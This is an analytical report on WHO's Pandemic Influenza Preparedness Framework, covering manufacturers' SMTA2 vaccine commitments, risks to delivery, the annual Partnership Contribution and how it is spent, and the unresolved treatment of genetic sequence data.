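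Those customers have contracts of their own. In a statement on an agreement for Latin America and the Caribbean, CSL Seqirus (2026) reported more than 30 partnerships with governments. The company had already agreed to supply 17 European countries and the European Commission in a pandemic (CSL Seqirus, 2025), and it won a contract with Canada in March 2026 (CSL Seqirus, 2026). PAHO (2026), WHO's regional office for the Americas, announced in May that the Latin American agreement reserves a fixed percentage of the company's worldwide pandemic output for participating countries. Seqirus says this is in addition to its commitment to WHO.

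Seqirus can meet two commitments set as percentages of its output however much vaccine it makes. An order for a fixed number of doses is harder to combine with them. If governments had ordered 20 million doses for the month in which Seqirus made only 16 million, the company would have had 14 million left after giving WHO its share, 6 million too few. WHO's contract entitles it to its doses at the same time as everyone else, but Seqirus would still have to explain the shortfall to governments that buy from it every year.

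The contracts with manufacturers also require a review at least every four years. WHO and the company check whether anything has changed that would affect delivery, and renegotiate if necessary. GSK's 2022 agreement replaced an earlier one, raising its promised donation from 7.5 to 8 percent and lowering the share it reserves from 2.5 to 2 percent, which kept the total at 10 percent.

### How much vaccine this adds up to

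By mid-2023, WHO estimated that it had secured more than 420 million doses, or about 10 percent of future pandemic vaccine production, which implies total production of roughly 4.2 billion doses. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* cites a similar world capacity of 4.13 billion doses in a moderate scenario, and 8.26 billion in the best case.

At two doses each, 420 million doses would protect about 210 million people, or roughly one person in forty worldwide. Two doses is a reasonable assumption for H5N1, because few people have any immunity to it. If one dose were enough, as it was for adults in the 2009 pandemic, the same supply would protect 420 million.

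This is more than five times the 78 million doses that WHO delivered in the 2009 pandemic, but far too little to vaccinate most people in developing countries. It could cover health workers and some of the people at highest risk, which may be the best use of early doses. Under the most common terms, WHO or the receiving countries would have to pay for a fifth of the doses.

None of this vaccine exists yet. *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* describes the companies' commitments as a virtual stockpile. WHO can't use it to contain an outbreak before factories start making pandemic vaccine, and doses would arrive in batches as production continued. Becton Dickinson's 25 million syringes would be enough for only about 6 percent of the 420 million doses, at one syringe per dose.

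The most recent figures, from WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, are slightly higher, at more than 100 signed agreements and about 11 percent of future pandemic vaccine production. If total production were still 4.2 billion doses, 11 percent would be about 460 million doses, enough for 230 million people at two doses each.

The number of agreements is a poor guide to the amount of vaccine secured, because an agreement with a university need not secure any doses. WHO's SMTA2 page lists 93 agreements: 76 with academic and research institutions, 15 with vaccine and antiviral makers, and two with makers of other products.

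No antiviral maker had signed by February 2023, according to Knowledge Ecology International, but WHO now reports up to 5 million treatment courses, fewer than one for every thousand people in the world. The figure for diagnostic kits was 250,000 at the end of 2025, the same number Quidel promised in 2016.

### Who has signed and who has not

In 2022, 44 percent of the 32 influenza vaccine and antiviral manufacturers that WHO counted had signed an SMTA2. The rate was the same as in 2021, and WHO was aiming for 50 percent in 2023. The low overall rate hides a large difference between big and small companies. WHO's figures work out as follows:

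| Pandemic production | Manufacturers | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| More than 75 million doses | 6 | 6 |
| 5 to 75 million doses | 10 | 7 |
| Less than 5 million doses | 16 | 1 |

The 18 manufacturers that hadn't signed were three medium-sized ones and 15 small ones. Even if each produced the maximum for its size group, together they would make fewer than 300 million doses. Ten percent of that is under 30 million, compared with the 420 million that WHO had already secured. More signatures from vaccine makers would add fairly little to the total, although a small manufacturer could still matter a lot to its own region. The non-signers' small output also helps explain how WHO could secure about a tenth of the world's production when most companies promised only a tenth of their own.

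Some of the 18 may have had no obligation to sign, because a company that makes only seasonal vaccine may never ask for a pandemic virus. Others may have got what they need through a private deal with a government, or by working from a genetic sequence instead of the virus. *Navigating the policy landscape* notes that the definition of PIP biological materials excludes sequence data.

Manufacturers also dislike the arrangement. Knowledge Ecology International describes the industry as unenthusiastic, and *Balancing Innovation and Equity* reports that the private sector doesn't consider the Framework's model fit for purpose. One complaint is that WHO invites companies to comment on its plans but, in their view, takes too little notice of what they say. But unhappiness doesn't always keep a company out. Sanofi, which employs one of the article's two authors, has promised a larger combined share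 than any other company on the list.

According to the same article, 15 manufacturers had binding contracts by October 2025, one more than Knowledge Ecology International had found in early 2023. WHO secured its first antivirals between those dates, so the new signatory may be an antiviral maker.

### Receiving the virus before signing

Under the written rules, an outside organisation signs an SMTA2 before it receives the virus. But WHO says that each shipment comes with a notice telling the recipient that it must sign an SMTA2 in exchange for using the material. A recipient that had already signed would have little need for this notice, which suggests that the virus often arrives before the contract is signed.

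The dates also make it likely that some companies received viruses before signing. The network was already sending candidate vaccine viruses to manufacturers and other outside laboratories between 2011 and early 2016, but 12 of the 14 vaccine makers' agreements in force in February 2023 dated from after that period. A few of these replaced earlier agreements, as GSK's did, so the dates don't prove that any particular company received a virus before signing.

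This weakens WHO's position. Before the shipment, a company that wants the virus has a reason to accept WHO's terms. Afterwards it can grow as much virus as it needs, and WHO can only remind it of what it owes. The company has no urgent reason to finish negotiating, especially when so many of the terms are unsettled.

The defence is that if a dangerous virus started spreading, nobody would want a laboratory to delay sending the vaccine strain while lawyers argued about liability. The model text allows for such cases when one recipient wants to pass a virus to another. Normally the new recipient must already have an agreement with WHO, and the sender must report the transfer. In exceptional circumstances, the Director-General may let the transfer go ahead and ask the new recipient to sign an agreement, then report this to the Advisory Group.

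An emergency can justify sending viruses to recipients that haven't signed a contract, but it is a weak reason to do so in quiet years, when a company could sign first and lose little by waiting. If a manufacturer signs well before a pandemic, WHO also doesn't have to choose between sending viruses quickly and keeping its leverage to get a signature. WHO gives this reason for concluding agreements now, and it has done so with the largest vaccine makers.

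The rules on passing viruses between outside organisations are otherwise fairly permissive. Anyone with an SMTA2 may exchange materials with anyone else who has one. The text is unclear on whether they must report the exchange, since the reporting duty appears in the article on further transfers but not in the one on exchanges. Without a report, WHO's register would show only the first recipient. As with transfers inside the network, the sender need not ask what the new recipient plans to do with the virus.

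### Using a virus through a contractor

The 2011 text defined recipients as entities that receive PIP biological materials from the network. A vaccine company could hire another laboratory to work with a virus on its behalf, for example to run tests that a regulator wanted. The company would get the results, but under this definition it could argue that it owed WHO nothing because it had never received the virus itself.

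In May 2019, the World Health Assembly amended the footnote that defines recipients, with effect from 28 May. The second edition of WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* explains that indirect use of the materials now requires an SMTA2 "under certain circumstances".

The amendment ties the obligation more closely to who benefits from a virus, and less to who holds it. It is harder to enforce than the original rule. The register records shipments, so it would list the contractor but probably not the company that hired it. A footnote in a model contract also can't bind a company that has never signed one. WHO can tell the company that it should sign, and could discourage laboratories from working for it, but only after learning of the arrangement. The amendment also covers only use of the physical materials, so a company that works from a sequence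 alone remains outside it.

### Whether the doses would arrive

Export bans are probably the most serious threat to delivery. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* reports that 104 countries banned or limited exports of vaccines and critical raw materials during COVID-19. The European Union authorised vaccine exports only if they didn't threaten its own purchase contracts. India exported vaccine at first, then restricted exports when infections rose at home. The United States restricted exports of raw materials that foreign factories needed. The article, whose two authors have industry experience, treats it as an open question whether companies could export up to 15 percent of their pandemic vaccine from countries such as India, the United States, South Korea and China.

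The contracts give WHO little recourse if a government blocks or seizes a manufacturer's supplies. Agreements signed in the Framework's early years excuse a manufacturer for delay or failure caused by force majeure, which they define to include embargoes, requisition and acts of government. A company would therefore not be in breach if its government seized its entire output. This is fair to the company, which can't ignore the law of the country where it operates, but it removes WHO's legal claim when poorer countries would need it most.

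WHO has asked governments for assurances that they would let companies deliver. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* proposes a firmer commitment, with countries agreeing in advance to exempt certain goods from export restrictions. Both approaches rightly focus on governments, since only a government can promise not to impose a ban. But an assurance given before a severe pandemic would still be hard to rely on during one, when ministers would face intense pressure to vaccinate their own people first.

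The 14 vaccine makers on Knowledge Ecology International's list include companies from Japan, China, India, South Korea, Thailand, France, Britain and the United States, so an export ban in one country would deprive WHO only of the doses made there. This spread would offer little protection if most of these governments imposed bans at the same time, and COVID-19 gives little reason to assume that they wouldn't.

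Purchase contracts could delay delivery even without a ban. GSK, for example, agreed to reserve 85 million doses for 12 European countries. Fierce Pharma's *With an eye on future pandemics, GSK will help set up 12* puts GSK's agreements with Europe, the United States, Canada and WHO at a total of at least 200 million doses. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* warns that countries without such contracts will have to wait, because manufacturers must fulfil those contracts first.

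WHO is better placed than a country with no contract, because it has its own binding agreement and its share of real-time production is supposed to come out of each batch alongside the other orders. But the model text has no clause that ranks WHO's share above or below a company's other commitments. If there weren't enough vaccine for everyone, WHO's priority would depend on the signed contracts and on how hard each customer pressed. A rich government could offer future orders or threaten to withhold them, while WHO buys little influenza vaccine and so has much less to bargain with.

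If a company refused to deliver, WHO could go to arbitration. *A roadmap to equity in pandemic preparedness, prevention and response* notes that these agreements bind the parties under private law even though the Framework itself is non-binding, which gives WHO a stronger claim than it had over the donors of 2009. The two sides must first try to settle the dispute by other means, and then agree on the conditions of the arbitration. A ruling could easily come after the first months of a pandemic, when vaccine is most valuable, and compensation wouldn't protect people who had already been infected.

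WHO could also threaten to cut a company off from the network's viruses, but it would be reluctant to do so during a pandemic, since that would reduce everyone's vaccine supply. Reputation may be a better safeguard, because a large manufacturer that publicly broke a promise to poor countries would damage its relations with governments and health agencies for years. It is hard to judge in advance whether the prospect of that damage would outweigh pressure from the company's main customers.

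No pandemic has yet tested these contracts. The reviews held every four years can reveal an outdated contract or a change in a company's circumstances, but not whether a health minister would let the first batches leave the country.

Delivery also depends on the receiving countries. According to *Balancing Innovation and Equity*, only 30 percent of low- and middle-income countries have regulators capable of approving a new influenza vaccine. Many have well-developed programmes for vaccinating children but little experience of vaccinating adults. In 2009, unfinished national plans delayed delivery of vaccine that WHO already had, and SMTA2 does nothing to prevent a repeat.

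WHO could receive fewer doses even if manufacturers honor their contracts. Companies make pandemic vaccine in the same factories as seasonal vaccine, and high- and upper-middle-income countries use 97 percent of the seasonal doses. Vaccination rates in some rich countries have recently fallen. If manufacturers respond by closing production lines, WHO's 10 percent share will amount to fewer doses.

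## The annual payment by manufacturers

Under section 6.14.3 of the Framework, manufacturers of influenza vaccines, diagnostics and medicines pay WHO an annual Partnership Contribution if they use GISRS. WHO has received this money since 2012, whereas companies' promises of pandemic vaccine take effect only in a pandemic. WHO spends most of the money on helping countries prepare, keeps some for the next influenza pandemic and uses the rest to run the Framework.

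The payment is separate from SMTA2, so a company that makes only seasonal vaccine owes it even if it never signs that contract.

### How WHO arrived at US$28 million

The companies' combined annual payment should equal half of what the network costs to run. WHO put the running costs at about US$56.5 million in 2010, and it asks the companies for a total of US$28 million a year.

The laboratories' running costs are used only to set the total the companies pay, which is half of those costs. WHO spends the money on pandemic preparedness more broadly rather than refunding the laboratories' bills, and its country support goes to low- and middle-income countries. A rich government that runs a large influenza laboratory can't claim its costs back from the fund.

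The drawback of basing the total on costs is that it doesn't rise with the industry's sales. If a bird flu scare doubled those sales, companies would still owe US$28 million between them.

### Who pays, and how much each

WHO uses an annual questionnaire to find the companies that owe money. According to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*, the questionnaire goes to existing contributors, to all companies and institutions that do influenza research and development, and to everyone listed in the virus register as having received pandemic viruses. This partly makes up for the register's gaps, because a company that gets its viruses some other way, or works only from genetic sequences, may still receive the questionnaire because of its research. But WHO can't easily see what a company does internally, so it depends a good deal on honest answers.

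Deciding how to divide the total among companies took longer than setting it. Intellectual Property Watch's *At WHO, Pharma Suggests Payment Plan For Influenza Virus Use* (2012) describes an October 2012 meeting at which WHO's Advisory Group was still discussing a payment formula with industry and civil society, well over a year after governments adopted the Framework. WHO was short of money and wanted companies to start paying by the end of the year. Companies' payments for 2012 were voluntary, and regular invoicing starts with 2013.

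The formula has to follow principles of transparency and equity and take account of each manufacturer's "nature and capacities", so a large vaccine maker should pay more than a small diagnostics company. If WHO divided the bill in proportion to influenza sales, for example, a company with 20 percent of the contributors' combined sales would owe US$5.6 million, and one with 0.1 percent would owe US$28,000. WHO's principles don't require a strictly proportional split, so the real invoices could differ a lot from these.

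Because the total is fixed, the other companies have to pay more if one gets a discount. If a company that paid US$2 million left the influenza business, the remaining contributors would have to cover that amount, or WHO would have to accept less than its target. Companies therefore have some interest in making sure that WHO finds all their competitors.

### What happens if a company doesn't pay

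WHO describes the annual payment in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Its *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework Partnership Contribution High-level Implementation Plan III* (2026) refers to a contribution "to be paid" by manufacturers that use the network, but the full plan, which covers 2024 to 2030, calls the same payments voluntary.

The annual payment may be more accurately described as voluntary in legal terms. The Framework doesn't bind companies, and its model contract, the SMTA2, doesn't list the payment among a recipient's commitments. Unless WHO added that duty to a particular company's contract, it would have little basis for taking the company to arbitration over an unpaid invoice.

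In its plan for 2024 to 2030, WHO treats late payment as a risk to manage. It says it will follow its standard procedures for identifying contributors and collecting money, adjust its projects to the funds available and, if necessary, ask the Advisory Group for guidance. It doesn't propose fines, interest or cutting a company off from the network's viruses. The Advisory Group can only advise, so referring a case to it mostly serves to inform experts from every WHO region that a company hasn't paid.

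### Companies pay late, but nearly all of them pay

Despite these weak sanctions, companies have paid almost everything WHO asked for. By June 2023, WHO had received between 97 and 99 percent of the total for every invoice year from 2013 to 2021.

Manufacturers probably pay partly because the sum is small. The American government's early vaccine orders in 2009 were worth US$650 million, about 23 times what the whole industry pays WHO in a year. A large manufacturer would gain little by refusing, and would risk its relations with a network it needs for its seasonal vaccine. The payment record is therefore evidence that companies will pay a modest sum to an organisation they deal with regularly, but not that they would hand over scarce vaccine in a pandemic.

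Companies are much less reliable about paying on time. WHO received 55 percent of the 2021 total and 52 percent of the 2022 total within the year they were due. Its target for 2023 was 100 percent. These figures slightly understate how promptly companies pay, because WHO sent the 2022 invoices only at the end of June, which left six months to pay within the year. But many companies took far longer. A year after WHO sent those invoices, 32 percent of the money, or about US$9 million, was still unpaid. WHO had received 71 percent of the 2021 total by June 2022, and 97 percent a year later.

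Late payment delays WHO's income more than it reduces it. Total receipts rose from US$256 million in June 2022 to US$282.9 million in June 2023 because manufacturers paid old debts, even though new ones were building up.

The delay can still disrupt projects. WHO had planned to spend US$27.9 million on preparedness in 2022 and 2023, but six months into that period it had allotted only US$14.6 million. A year later, with six months left, slow spending was a bigger problem than slow payment. WHO had allotted nearly all of the budget, which had grown to US$30 million, but had spent or committed only US$18.3 million, or 61 percent.

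By 2026, WHO had collected about US$350 million. Full payment would have come to about US$382 million, made up of US$28 million a year from 2013 to 2025 and, judging from WHO's earlier figures, roughly US$18 million in voluntary payments for 2012. The shortfall of about US$32 million is slightly more than one year's bill, which fits the pattern of companies paying late. The US$350 million figure is too rounded to show whether they paid the 2024 and 2025 invoices any faster.

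### Where the money goes

WHO first sets aside 10 percent of the contributions for the Framework's secretariat. This pays for the Advisory Group's meetings, the SMTA2 negotiations and reports to governments. WHO then puts 70 percent of the remainder toward preparedness and 30 percent into a reserve for the next influenza pandemic. Of the original US$28 million, that is US$2.8 million for the secretariat, US$17.64 million for preparedness and US$7.56 million for the reserve.

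WHO also charges for its general administration. The charge is 13 percent of direct spending on preparedness and the secretariat, and 7 percent on the response reserve. WHO's illustrative budget for each year from 2024 to 2030 shows what is left:

| Use | US$ million a year |
|---|---|
| Laboratories and surveillance | 5.10 |
| Policies and pandemic plans | 3.75 |
| Access to vaccines and other products | 3.25 |
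| Community protection, including work against misinformation | 3.00 |
| Preparedness money not yet assigned | 0.51 |
| Response reserve | 7.07 |
| Secretariat | 2.48 |
| WHO administration charge | 2.85 |

Of the money for the four preparedness programmes, US$10.1 million is for work in regions and countries and US$5 million is for WHO headquarters. Regional and country work therefore receives a little over a third of what companies pay. This is less than the term "benefit-sharing" might suggest, though some headquarters work, such as developing guidance or running global laboratory quality tests, also helps countries.

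The reserve had reached US$76.7 million by June 2023, including interest. WHO had spent none of it, even during COVID-19, because the money is for an influenza pandemic. WHO collected about US$67 million more between June 2023 and 2026, which would have added about US$18 million to the reserve if WHO kept saving the same share.

WHO intends the reserve to cover the first costs of a pandemic, before governments and other donors provide more, and it is too small to do much beyond that. About a fifth of the vaccine that manufacturers have promised, some 84 million doses, isn't free. If WHO spent the whole reserve of US$76.7 million on those doses, it would have about 91 cents for each and nothing left for transport or syringes. Still, the reserve would at least allow WHO to start work at once, whereas in 2009 it had to rely on donors who decided during the pandemic what to give.

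More than a quarter of each year's income is set aside and contributes nothing to preparedness until a pandemic arrives. The Advisory Group can recommend a different split, but the proportions have stayed the same since the Framework began.

### How WHO chooses countries

WHO's regional offices take three steps to choose which countries to support. They draw up a profile of each low- and middle-income country, decide which to put first, and then ask those governments to confirm that they will do the work. For laboratory and surveillance money, the profile covers whether a country has a national influenza centre, how well it did in WHO's laboratory quality tests, whether it reports data on time, and whether it has sent influenza samples to a collaborating centre in the past three years.

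The payment could give WHO some influence over governments, which face no penalty under the Framework if they stop sharing viruses. WHO says it will remind countries that it expects them to share viruses with pandemic potential, and that it may withdraw money from a country that isn't committed to its agreed projects. But sharing viruses is not a strict condition of support. The regional offices ask whether a country's performance could improve, so a poor record on sending samples may strengthen its case for support. This makes sense if the country lacks trained staff or couriers, but less sense if its government is withholding viruses on purpose.

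A panel of eight outside experts reviews the spending plans before each two-year period. Because the Advisory Group's members come from member states, WHO avoids conflicts of interest by letting the group comment only on the criteria for choosing countries. A health ministry that receives money must agree to public reporting on its progress.

### Has the money made countries better prepared?

For January 2022 to June 2023, WHO reported 151 training sessions on detecting and responding to outbreaks, in 61 countries. It also reported 50 laboratory training activities that reached 83 countries, and 267 training sessions, visits and other kinds of help with reporting influenza data. These figures show that WHO used the money for roughly what it had promised, but not whether anyone became better at detecting a new virus.

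Activity counts also rise and fall for reasons that have little to do with preparedness. In 2020 and 2021, WHO counted 430 outbreak training sessions, also in 61 countries. That was 71 percent more than in the previous two years, presumably mainly because of COVID-19. The later figure of 151 covers only eighteen months, but the monthly rate was still much lower.

Outside reviews led WHO to report more on results. The 2016 review of the Framework recommended progress reports with overall measures of success. A separate evaluation of spending under the 2013 to 2016 plan aimed, among other things, to measure the money's short-, medium- and longer-term impact, according to WHO's *External evaluation of the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Partnership Contribution* (2025). That was ambitious, because the most important impact is on how well countries would cope with an influenza pandemic, and there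 hadn't been one in that period. After an external mid-term review in 2021, WHO changed its indicators again and began reporting on the new ones in 2022. The new indicators are better, but the change makes it harder to follow progress from the fund's early years.

The main results for countries under the new indicators are in WHO's report to June 2023:

| Measure | 2021 baseline | 2022 | Target for 2023 |
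|---|---|---|---|
| Funded countries reporting to FluNet, WHO's database of influenza test results | 90% | 91% | 90% |
| Funded countries reporting to FluID, its database of influenza illness | 71% | 79% | 80% |
| Countries with a new or updated influenza vaccination policy | 33 | 47 | 48 |
| Funded countries with a regulatory approach in place (of 48) | 41 | 48 | 48 |
| Funded countries with a new or updated pandemic plan (of 65) | 37 | 37 | 45 |

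(The vaccination policy figures are a year older than the column headings suggest.)

These measures are better evidence than training counts, and most of them improved. The number of countries reporting to FluID rose from about 29 to 34. Pandemic plans were the disappointing exception, with no change in a year, even though unfinished national plans had delayed vaccine deliveries in 2009.

Some of these measures still reflect real ability better than others. All 48 funded countries had a regulatory approach in place by 2022, but *Balancing Innovation and Equity* found that only 30 percent of low- and middle-income countries had regulators capable of approving a new influenza vaccine. The two figures cover different groups of countries, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that adopting an approach is much easier than building a regulator that can use it under pressure.

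WHO's measure of virus sharing fell from 80 percent in 2021 to 57 percent in 2022, but the number of countries that didn't share viruses was three in both years. The 2021 figure covered 15 countries, according to WHO's report to June 2022, so 12 of them shared viruses. The 2022 figure covered seven countries, and four shared.

These figures also don't measure how much of the improvement came from the companies' money. Governments and other donors pay for influenza work too, and COVID-19 brought far more attention to laboratories. According to WHO, the number of countries able to sequence genomes rose from 105 to 150 after COVID-19 began. A country that received influenza money over those years would probably have improved without it.

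Comparing funded countries with unfunded ones wouldn't settle the matter either, unless the comparison allowed for how WHO chose which to fund. WHO picks countries that need help, which would make the programme look less effective than it is, but it also picks governments that seem committed, which would have the opposite effect.

Some of the most useful evidence comes from consultants WHO hired while preparing the 2024 to 2030 plan. They reviewed earlier reports, held 19 group interviews and collected more than 30 survey responses, mostly in June and July 2022. Interviewees included officials from funded countries, network scientists, companies that pay the contribution and WHO's own staff. Several said that influenza preparations had helped with COVID-19. One reported that influenza plans had become the template for hospitals' COVID-19 planning. Another said their country couldn't have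 expanded its public communication work without the earlier support. WHO adds that small sums spent on respiratory care in countries such as Armenia, Bolivia and Nepal had prepared health workers to set up triage when COVID-19 arrived.

This is the closest the preparedness money has come to being tested, and the result is encouraging. But most of these people had received, managed or provided the money, and nobody compared their countries with similar ones that got none. The head of the Egyptian Drug Authority, which also received support, credits WHO's help through the Framework with helping Egypt become the first African country to reach the third level of WHO's regulatory scale for both vaccines and medicines. Reaching that level is an improvement by an outside standard, but his statement is the only evidence that the Framework contributed to it, and there is no comparison here either.

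WHO had paid for studies of how much illness influenza causes, and 48 countries now had estimates. But the people consulted said that governments had made little use of them in setting policy, so counting finished studies would have overstated the programme's success. One said that COVID-19 had done much more than any such study to convince countries to prepare.

### Is US$28 million enough?

The sum is small for a worldwide programme. WHO plans to spend US$3.6 million a year on laboratories and surveillance in regions and countries. In 2022, 43 funded countries were reporting, or were meant to report, influenza data. If WHO supported the same number under the new plan, each would get an average of about US$84,000 a year, before subtracting any regional costs. That could pay for training, supplies and some staff time, but would cover only a small part of the cost of building a laboratory.

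The total has also lost value, because it is still based on the network's costs in 2010. WHO assumes in its plan that the total will stay at US$28 million a year until 2030. If prices rise by an average of 2.5 percent a year over those two decades, the payment would have to be about US$46 million in 2030 to buy what US$28 million bought in 2010.

WHO has always presented the money as a supplement. In May 2012 the Director-General told WHO's Executive Board that it was only meant to help countries build their capacities, with more going to those in greater need. The money would not generally pay for equipment unless a country was taking its own initiative. In 2026 Huvos, who heads the Framework's secretariat, described the funds as limited by nature and said that they add to existing money and, where possible, attract more.

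Calling the payment a supplement is a fair answer to anyone who expects the companies to fund the whole world's preparations, which are mainly a job for governments, but it doesn't address inflation. A supplement can lose value like any other payment, and the same argument would work equally well for US$10 million or US$50 million. Under the rule, manufacturers pay half of the network's running costs, so the natural remedy would be to estimate those costs again. The new figure would probably be higher, if only because of inflation.

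In March 2023 the Advisory Group discussed updating the total annual payment and revising the formula that divides it among manufacturers. WHO still gives the total as US$28 million.

Raising the annual payment carries some risk, because WHO has few ways to make an unwilling company pay. Many contributors already pay late, and a sharp increase could lead some of them to stop paying. A gradual rise in line with inflation would be easier to defend, since companies would only keep paying what they accepted at the start, in real terms.

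## Genetic sequences: using a virus without receiving it

Under SMTA2, a manufacturer owes WHO vaccine or other help because it has received a virus from the network. But a company can do much of the work of developing a vaccine from genetic sequence data, the recorded order of the virus's genetic letters. It can download this data from a database in minutes without having to sign a contract with WHO. When governments adopted the Framework in 2011, they did not decide what the user of a sequence should owe, if anything, and they still haven't.

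### What the definition leaves out

The PIP biological materials listed in WHO's 2011 text are all physical. They include patient specimens, viruses grown from those specimens, and the modified viruses that network laboratories prepare for vaccine makers. They also include RNA (the molecule that carries an influenza virus's genes) extracted from a virus, and DNA copies of complete genes. The text defines genetic sequences separately, as the order of the building blocks in DNA or RNA, and doesn't include them in the list. SMTA2 applies only to listed materials "transferred to the Recipient".

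The contract therefore covers a tube of viral RNA but not a text file of its sequence. The list covers modified viruses only if network laboratories developed them, so a vaccine strain that a company built from a published sequence would seem to fall outside it. In 2016 a Seqirus representative, speaking for several trade groups, also said that sequence data are not PIP biological materials (Intellectual Property Watch, 2016).

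The omission was deliberate, because negotiators couldn't agree on how to handle sequences. In the text, members recognised that open access to influenza sequences is important to public health, but also that some countries regarded publication as sensitive. They asked the Director-General to consult the Advisory Group on how to continue the discussion.

The network's own collaborating centres should upload the sequences of pandemic viruses to a publicly accessible database within three months of finishing the sequencing. These laboratories are supposed to give companies a virus only under contract, but they publish the sequences without one, and a company that has the sequence may not need the virus.

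### How far a company can get without a virus

Makers of traditional influenza vaccines grow the virus in eggs or cells, so they need a sample of it to start with. Some newer vaccines need only one of the virus's genes, usually the one for a surface protein that the immune system recognises. An mRNA vaccine delivers that gene's instructions, and the vaccinated person's cells make the protein. A company can design such a vaccine from the sequence alone. Well-equipped laboratories can also recreate an influenza virus from its sequence, so even a company that uses older methods might not need a shipment of the virus.

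Suppose a company that makes mRNA vaccines decides to develop one against H5N1. It downloads a sequence published by a collaborating centre and never asks the network for a virus. The company has no SMTA2 and does not appear in the virus register.

The company would still depend on the network in some ways. It would want to know which strain to target, but WHO publishes that advice. It might also want potency reagents, the standard substances that manufacturers use to check that a vaccine is strong enough. Whether an mRNA vaccine needs the same reagents as an egg-grown one depends on which potency test the regulator accepts. The network's essential regulatory laboratories provide these reagents on request to manufacturers in all member states. The 2011 text defines them separately from PIP biological materials, so the company could probably get them without signing an SMTA2. But requesting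 them would make it hard for the company to deny that it uses the network, and companies that use the network owe the annual payment.

The company's greatest need would probably be a real virus for testing. Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO Members Consider Possible Changes To Pandemic Influenza Framework* gives three parties' views from October 2018. WHO officials said that regulators would require testing against a real virus, and that the prospect of a vaccine reaching the market without it was very theoretical. Alan Hay, a former director of the London collaborating centre who worked for the sequence database GISAID, said that only the actual virus could confirm that the vaccine provoked the right immune response. The International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers & Associations (IFPMA) went further and said there was no evidence of a loophole, because manufacturers would need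 physical materials for a long time.

IFPMA had an interest in that conclusion, but WHO's officials had little reason to play down a gap in their own system. If the mRNA company got its test virus from the network, it would have to sign an SMTA2. If it hired a laboratory that already had the virus, the 2019 amendment on indirect use should also require it to sign one.

That safeguard depends on regulators' testing rules, which WHO doesn't control and which could change as regulators gain experience with mRNA vaccines. A company could also get a virus directly from a government, since the Framework permits private deals, or from a laboratory outside the network. Even when the safeguard works, the company may have finished designing its vaccine before WHO has any reason to contact it.

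Companies that have already signed are less of a concern. The model SMTA2 sets the vaccine share as a percentage of a company's pandemic vaccine production and doesn't limit it to vaccine made from a network virus. A signatory that switched to sequences would therefore seem to owe the same share, unless its contract defined production more narrowly. The gap matters most for newcomers. Neither Moderna nor Pfizer, known for their mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, was among the 14 vaccine makers with agreements in February 2023. Neither sold an influenza vaccine at the time, so their absence doesn't suggest they were avoiding WHO, but the 2011 negotiators didn't have companies like them in mind.

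### Attempts to close the gap

The Advisory Group began work on sequences in June 2013, after GISAID asked how the Framework applied to them. WHO's *Review of the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2017), which contains the 2016 reviewers' report, describes the work of two expert groups. The first studied how scientists used sequences and whether anyone could trace them, and concluded in 2014 that benefit-sharing must not slow data sharing. The second described the features of a good data-sharing system, such as prompt submission and a record of each sequence's source.

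WHO staff also wrote the Advisory Group a paper on two ways to monitor the use of sequence data. Upstream monitoring happens when someone gets the data, for example by downloading a sequence. Downstream monitoring starts from finished products and involves checking whether their makers used the data.

The 2016 reviewers recommended that governments consider adding sequence data to the definition of PIP biological materials, and warned that the Framework could otherwise lose its relevance. They were right about the direction of the technology, but their remedy was incomplete. They acknowledged that nobody had agreed on what to trace or what should trigger benefit-sharing. If the definition had changed and the other rules had not, laboratories could have given sequences to outsiders only under an SMTA2. They could no longer have published sequences in an open database, which their terms of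 reference tell them to do.

Governments didn't adopt the recommendation. According to WHO, the World Health Assembly instead asked in May 2017 for a "thorough and deliberative analysis" covering the consequences of acting and of not acting. *Consultation On Future Of WHO Pandemic Flu Programme To Look At Seasonal* (Saez, 2017) describes WHO's outline for that analysis. WHO's staff thought that monitoring all access to sequences was unlikely to be feasible and suggested monitoring products instead. They also noted that many more laboratories use sequences than receive viruses, and that most of them make no profit from the data. WHO could spend a lot of money pursuing contracts with laboratories that had little to offer.

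At the Assembly in May 2018, Indonesia said sequence data should count as biological material under the Framework. Thailand agreed, while Japan warned against anything that would hinder access for research. Brazil persuaded the Assembly to bring the deadline for the final analysis forward by a year, to 2019.

WHO published a draft in September 2018 with three approaches: keep the definition unchanged, add sequence data or synthetic materials to it, or handle benefit-sharing for sequences through another mechanism. About 115 people, including representatives of 37 member states, discussed the draft that October. They disagreed about whether sequence technology threatened the principle of sharing viruses and benefits on an equal footing and, if so, how serious and immediate the threat was. WHO reports that the Advisory Group saw views converging towards keeping the Framework's existing scope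 for the time being.

In January 2019 WHO's Executive Board couldn't agree on the full text of a decision. In May the Assembly amended the footnote on indirect use, the only change WHO mentions in its note on the second edition of the Framework, published in January 2022. The National Academies still listed the handling of sequence data as an open issue that year.

The definition does not appear to have changed since, so in 2026 a company can still download a pandemic influenza sequence without owing vaccine to WHO. Governments now have much of this debate in the negotiations on other pathogens, where proposals such as the Government of Malaysia's *Submission of Text Proposal on the Annex on Pathogen Access and Benefits-Sharing* (2025) cover sequence information as well as physical materials.

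### GISAID and the anonymous databases

Most of the network's laboratories put their influenza sequences in a database run by GISAID, the Global Initiative on Sharing All Influenza Data. The database opened in 2008, partly to give scientists and governments an alternative to databases that let anyone take data without conditions. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Asked To Speed Up Exploration Of Including Flu Virus Information* explains that GISAID's users must identify themselves and accept an access agreement, while public-domain databases such as GenBank require no registration, login or agreement.

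GISAID describes its terms as a licence between the contributor of a sequence and its user. Contributors keep their rights to the data, and users must acknowledge the contributors. This partly addresses Indonesia's complaint about scientific credit. GenBank, where Indonesia had its H5N1 sequences placed in 2006, offered no way to find out who used them.

A study for the Convention on Biological Diversity, quoted by Health Policy Watch, found useful lessons in GISAID's conditional access. It also argued that for some pathogens, biosecurity was a reason to identify users and track what they did with the data. GISAID does identify users, but a user's name reveals little about what they intend, and requiring a login can't stop them from passing on a copy.

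The larger weakness is that the same sequence may be available elsewhere. One passage of the Framework can be read as an instruction for laboratories to submit sequences to both GISAID and GenBank, and the 2016 reviewers recommended clarifying that one database was enough. Once a sequence is in GenBank, nobody can tell whether a vaccine company, a student or an AI developer collecting training data has copied it.

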